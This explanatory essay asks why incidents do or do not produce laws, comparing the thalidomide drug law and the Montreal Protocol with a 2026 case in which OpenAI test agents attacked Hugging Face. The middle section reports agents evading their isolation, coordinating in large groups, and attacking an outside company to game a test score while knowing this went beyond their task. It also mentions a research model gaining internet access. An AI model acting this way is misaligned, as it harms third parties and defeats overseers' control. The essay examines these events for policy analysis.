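This theory is easy to apply after the fact, because someone can always say that the window was open if a law passes, or that the solution wasn't ready if it fails. But the theory does make one testable prediction, that an incident will tend to produce a law somebody had already drafted, even if that law doesn't fit the incident very well.

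### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

US drug law fits that prediction twice. In October 1937, a company began selling an antibacterial drug dissolved in a chemical related to antifreeze. The law didn't require safety tests, and the company had tested the product's taste and colour but not its safety. Reports of deaths arrived within days. Congress finally gave serious attention to bills that had been making little progress, and from 1938 companies had to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The historian John Swann recounts these events in *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator.

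Companies still didn't have to prove that a drug worked. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the industry in 1959, mainly because he thought drugs cost too much. Witnesses told him that some were also useless. He introduced a bill in 1961. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

In September 1960, a company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in more than 40 countries, where doctors also gave it to women with morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the agency, thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research. After a British journal reported nerve damage in patients, she asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors, but they backed her.

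Kelsey did not yet know that thalidomide caused birth defects. In Germany, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz was trying to explain why so many babies were being born with missing or shortened limbs. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about a fifth of the mothers first told him they had taken the drug, but half did when he asked about it specifically. In November 1961, he announced that he suspected thalidomide. William McBride had independently reached the same conclusion in Australia.

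Kelsey had prevented a disaster in the United States, but hardly anyone noticed. A cardiologist who had seen the injured babies in Europe told Congress about them in 1962, but newspapers published only a few reports. In July, Kefauver and his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which ran it on the front page. President Kennedy warned the country about thalidomide in August. Both houses passed Kefauver's bill unanimously on 2 October, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

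Thalidomide caused birth defects in at least 8,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 in the United States. About ten of the 17 cases came from a so-called clinical trial, in which the company had sent the drug to more than 1,000 doctors. Voters normally cannot see the harm a regulator prevents, but the victims abroad showed Americans what would have happened without Kelsey.

The law fit the disaster only loosely. Its most important new rule required companies to prove that a drug was effective, but thalidomide worked well as a sedative. The drug was unsafe, and the 1938 law had already allowed Kelsey to hold it back. Proof of effectiveness was part of the remedy Kefauver had already prepared. Congress dropped his price controls, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, and the FDA drafted additions to prevent another thalidomide. One of the new rules required informed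 consent from people in drug trials.

The law also had drawbacks. The FDA's approvals of new single drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year to 15.7 in the following decade. Critics blamed the new rules for holding back research and raising prices, although some of the missing drugs presumably wouldn't have worked.

Congress had advantages in the thalidomide case that legislators considering frontier AI lack. By the time it voted, the link between the drug and the birth defects was well established, and the dispute had been over how much more proof the government should demand from companies. The country already had a regulator with experienced staff, and patients could take another sedative instead.

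### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

The treaty to protect the ozone layer is a more encouraging precedent for people worried about extreme AI risks, because governments signed it before anyone could identify a person harmed by ozone loss.

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone there. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so its loss would eventually cause more skin cancer. Manufacturers objected that nobody had measured any ozone loss. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but in March 1985 an international convention in Vienna committed governments only to research and cooperation.

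Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. Nobody had predicted such a large loss there. Some researchers blamed CFCs, while others suspected air currents or the solar cycle. Researchers were still collecting the decisive measurements by aircraft when 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

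It isn't clear how much the hole had to do with that. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later played down its influence on the talks, because scientists could not yet explain the hole. The hole probably did more to strengthen the treaty afterwards. In 1988, once the evidence against CFCs was much firmer, DuPont, the largest manufacturer, announced that it would stop making them. Two years later, governments agreed to phase them out completely.

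Negotiators had a workable remedy in 1987. The Vienna convention had provided a framework for the talks, a few large companies made most of the gases, and officials could measure cuts in tonnes. Substitutes seemed achievable. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. AI has no unit of measurement equivalent to a tonne of CFCs, as the argument over perplexity showed. The ozone talks also did not involve a technology that countries feared a rival could use to dominate the world.

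| Incident | What people could see | What experts still disputed | What remedy was ready | How long a law or treaty took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Thousands of injured babies abroad, 17 in the US | Little about the cause | Kefauver's bill, and a regulator to enforce it | Under three months from the front-page story |
| Ozone hole | Measurements of ozone above Antarctica | What had caused the hole | A framework convention and planned talks | 28 months from the discovery's publication |
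| Hugging Face break-in | An attack on one company, with no reported injuries | What it implied about more capable AI | State disclosure laws, but no federal bill with broad support | No federal law after almost five months |

### Seven hundred agents attack a company

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks began to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI later invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, to investigate what the agents had done and why. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

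OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised joint projects, with some agents coordinating and assigning work to others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but went ahead. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

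The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though METR said the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions.

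Observers drew different lessons because they focused on different failures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, thought the main problem was what the agents were willing to do. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he told senators that the models had apparently received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. He expects companies that automate their research to run agent groups hundreds of times larger, and fears that a similar failure in a year or two might go unnoticed until it is too late.

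California's attorney general treated the same event as corporate carelessness. A skeptic could add that the agents were cheating on a badly designed test, which is very different from seeking power over humanity. Kokotajlo's side can reply that instrumental convergence doesn't require a desire for power, only a goal, even one as narrow as a test score.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers examine the causes of the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* at LessWrong, an online forum, objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation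 Safety Board has after a US plane crash, and thought the law should require it for serious enough incidents.

After a plane crash, investigators usually establish what failed before legislators choose a remedy. Legislators could blame this incident on the faulty tasks, the weak isolation, the models' aims or the lack of outside supervision, and each explanation suggests a different law. The incident also left no wreckage to film, and the public had to depend on OpenAI's account and a technical report by people OpenAI had invited.

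### Why a resignation drew more attention

The break-in alarmed the public much less than a social media post did eight weeks later. In the post, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He had worked in AI research for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for roughly four months at Anthropic. The post had more than 150 million views within days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

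The heads of both companies had signed the extinction statement in 2023, so the warning was hardly new. But Coxon had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, which made it hard to accuse him of trying to raise their value. Current staff also supported him publicly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who put the risk of extinction above 10%, said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, said that without more robust alignment he would expect people to lose control of superintelligence permanently.

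In Axios's view, researchers and the public understood these numbers differently. A researcher may give a 10% estimate to express great uncertainty about something unprecedented. To most other people, it sounds like an aircraft maker's head of safety admitting that the company's next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

Company representatives ran into this problem at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, when the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each of them to quantify the risk of the worst case. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Dwyer's reasoning would make sense to anyone who thinks the probability can't be measured,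 but it left Menin without the usual means of deciding how strict a rule to write.

Coxon's post shows that a danger can get onto the agenda without an incident. But the post could not provide the evidence that an incident does. Anyone who doubted the warning could say that Coxon was mistaken, and several powerful people did.

### How Washington reacted

A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, but they wanted different things. Ted Lieu promoted a bill to make developers build in a "kill switch" that a person could operate. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar prepared their ban on superintelligence, and Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Among Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session, while Nathaniel Moran called for prudent policymaking that would let AI flourish.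 *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described federal lawmakers as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage.

Some Democrats were unconvinced too. The party's most senior member on one House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong". The lawmaker added that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility, but still supported a select committee because it would spare their staff the work of learning about AI.

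The House also had only four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. After the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with them. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

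President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" in mid-September. At the end of the month he signed an agreement setting out voluntary steps for the companies, which Izaguirre says largely allows them to police themselves. A voluntary agreement was the quickest remedy available, since it needed no vote in Congress and the companies had already said they wanted to be careful. The agreement fits Kingdon's account well, and it left the companies free to decide how much to change.

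Trump's tone then softened. On 4 October he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). He now accepted that someone should manage the danger he had earlier denied, but not that the law should require much of companies.

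### What had changed by December

Politicians paid more attention to extreme risks in the summer and autumn of 2026. Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, and New York's council considered requiring outside approval for AI systems used in the city. Federal proposals also became stronger, and by early December members of Congress had put forward three that would let the government block a dangerous model.

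Companies also changed their practices, though it is harder to say by how much. OpenAI extended its monitoring to reinforcement learning, and Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators. Kokotajlo told senators on 30 September that the companies had not yet meaningfully slowed down. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, but it resumed on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Kokotajlo's test is whether progress towards automated AI research slows at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wants them to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from about half to perhaps a tenth, a much larger change than an eleven-day pause.

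No binding federal law on extreme AI risks had passed by early December. One explanation is that legislation takes time. Less than three months had passed since Coxon's post, and Congress was away for much of that time. The 1962 drug law passed quickly only because Kefauver had already been working on the subject for three years. Many Democrats said in September that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority, and the party has since won control of Congress.

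The other explanation is that an incident without mass casualties isn't enough to produce a law. The break-in's main victim was a company, and few voters can picture themselves in its place. Politicians who doubted the larger danger before July could keep doubting it. If this is right, Congress will hold hearings and draft bills but won't pass a law until people die, and possibly not until some time after that.

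The historical cases give more support to the first explanation, with some reservations. Governments agreed to cut CFCs without any identifiable victims, and Congress acted on thalidomide after 17 American births, so action does not require many deaths at home. In both cases, however, people could see or measure some physical damage, and they had a remedy that enough of them could accept. The break-in caused no physical damage that people could see or measure, and no remedy had enough support. By December the remedies were more developed, but their supporters still disagreed about whether a model should need approval before release, and President Trump opposed robust regulation.

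The next two years should show which explanation is better. If Congress passes one of the proposals in 2027 without another major incident, it mostly needed time. If the bills stall as attention moves on, as it did from the levees of New Orleans, the lack of casualties will look more important. Companies keep testing more capable agents, so a second break-in could revive attention before then, and Congress would already have several bills to consider.

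Even a disaster that killed many people might produce the wrong law. Kefauver's bill mostly addressed problems other than the harm thalidomide had done. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent heavily on protecting passenger jets, and Healy and Malhotra think it may have spent too much. An AI-assisted biological attack might lead to strict rules on the information models can provide about viruses, but none on agents that escape during testing. People who fear a permanent loss of control over AI think the first incident large enough to persuade everyone could also be impossible to recover from.
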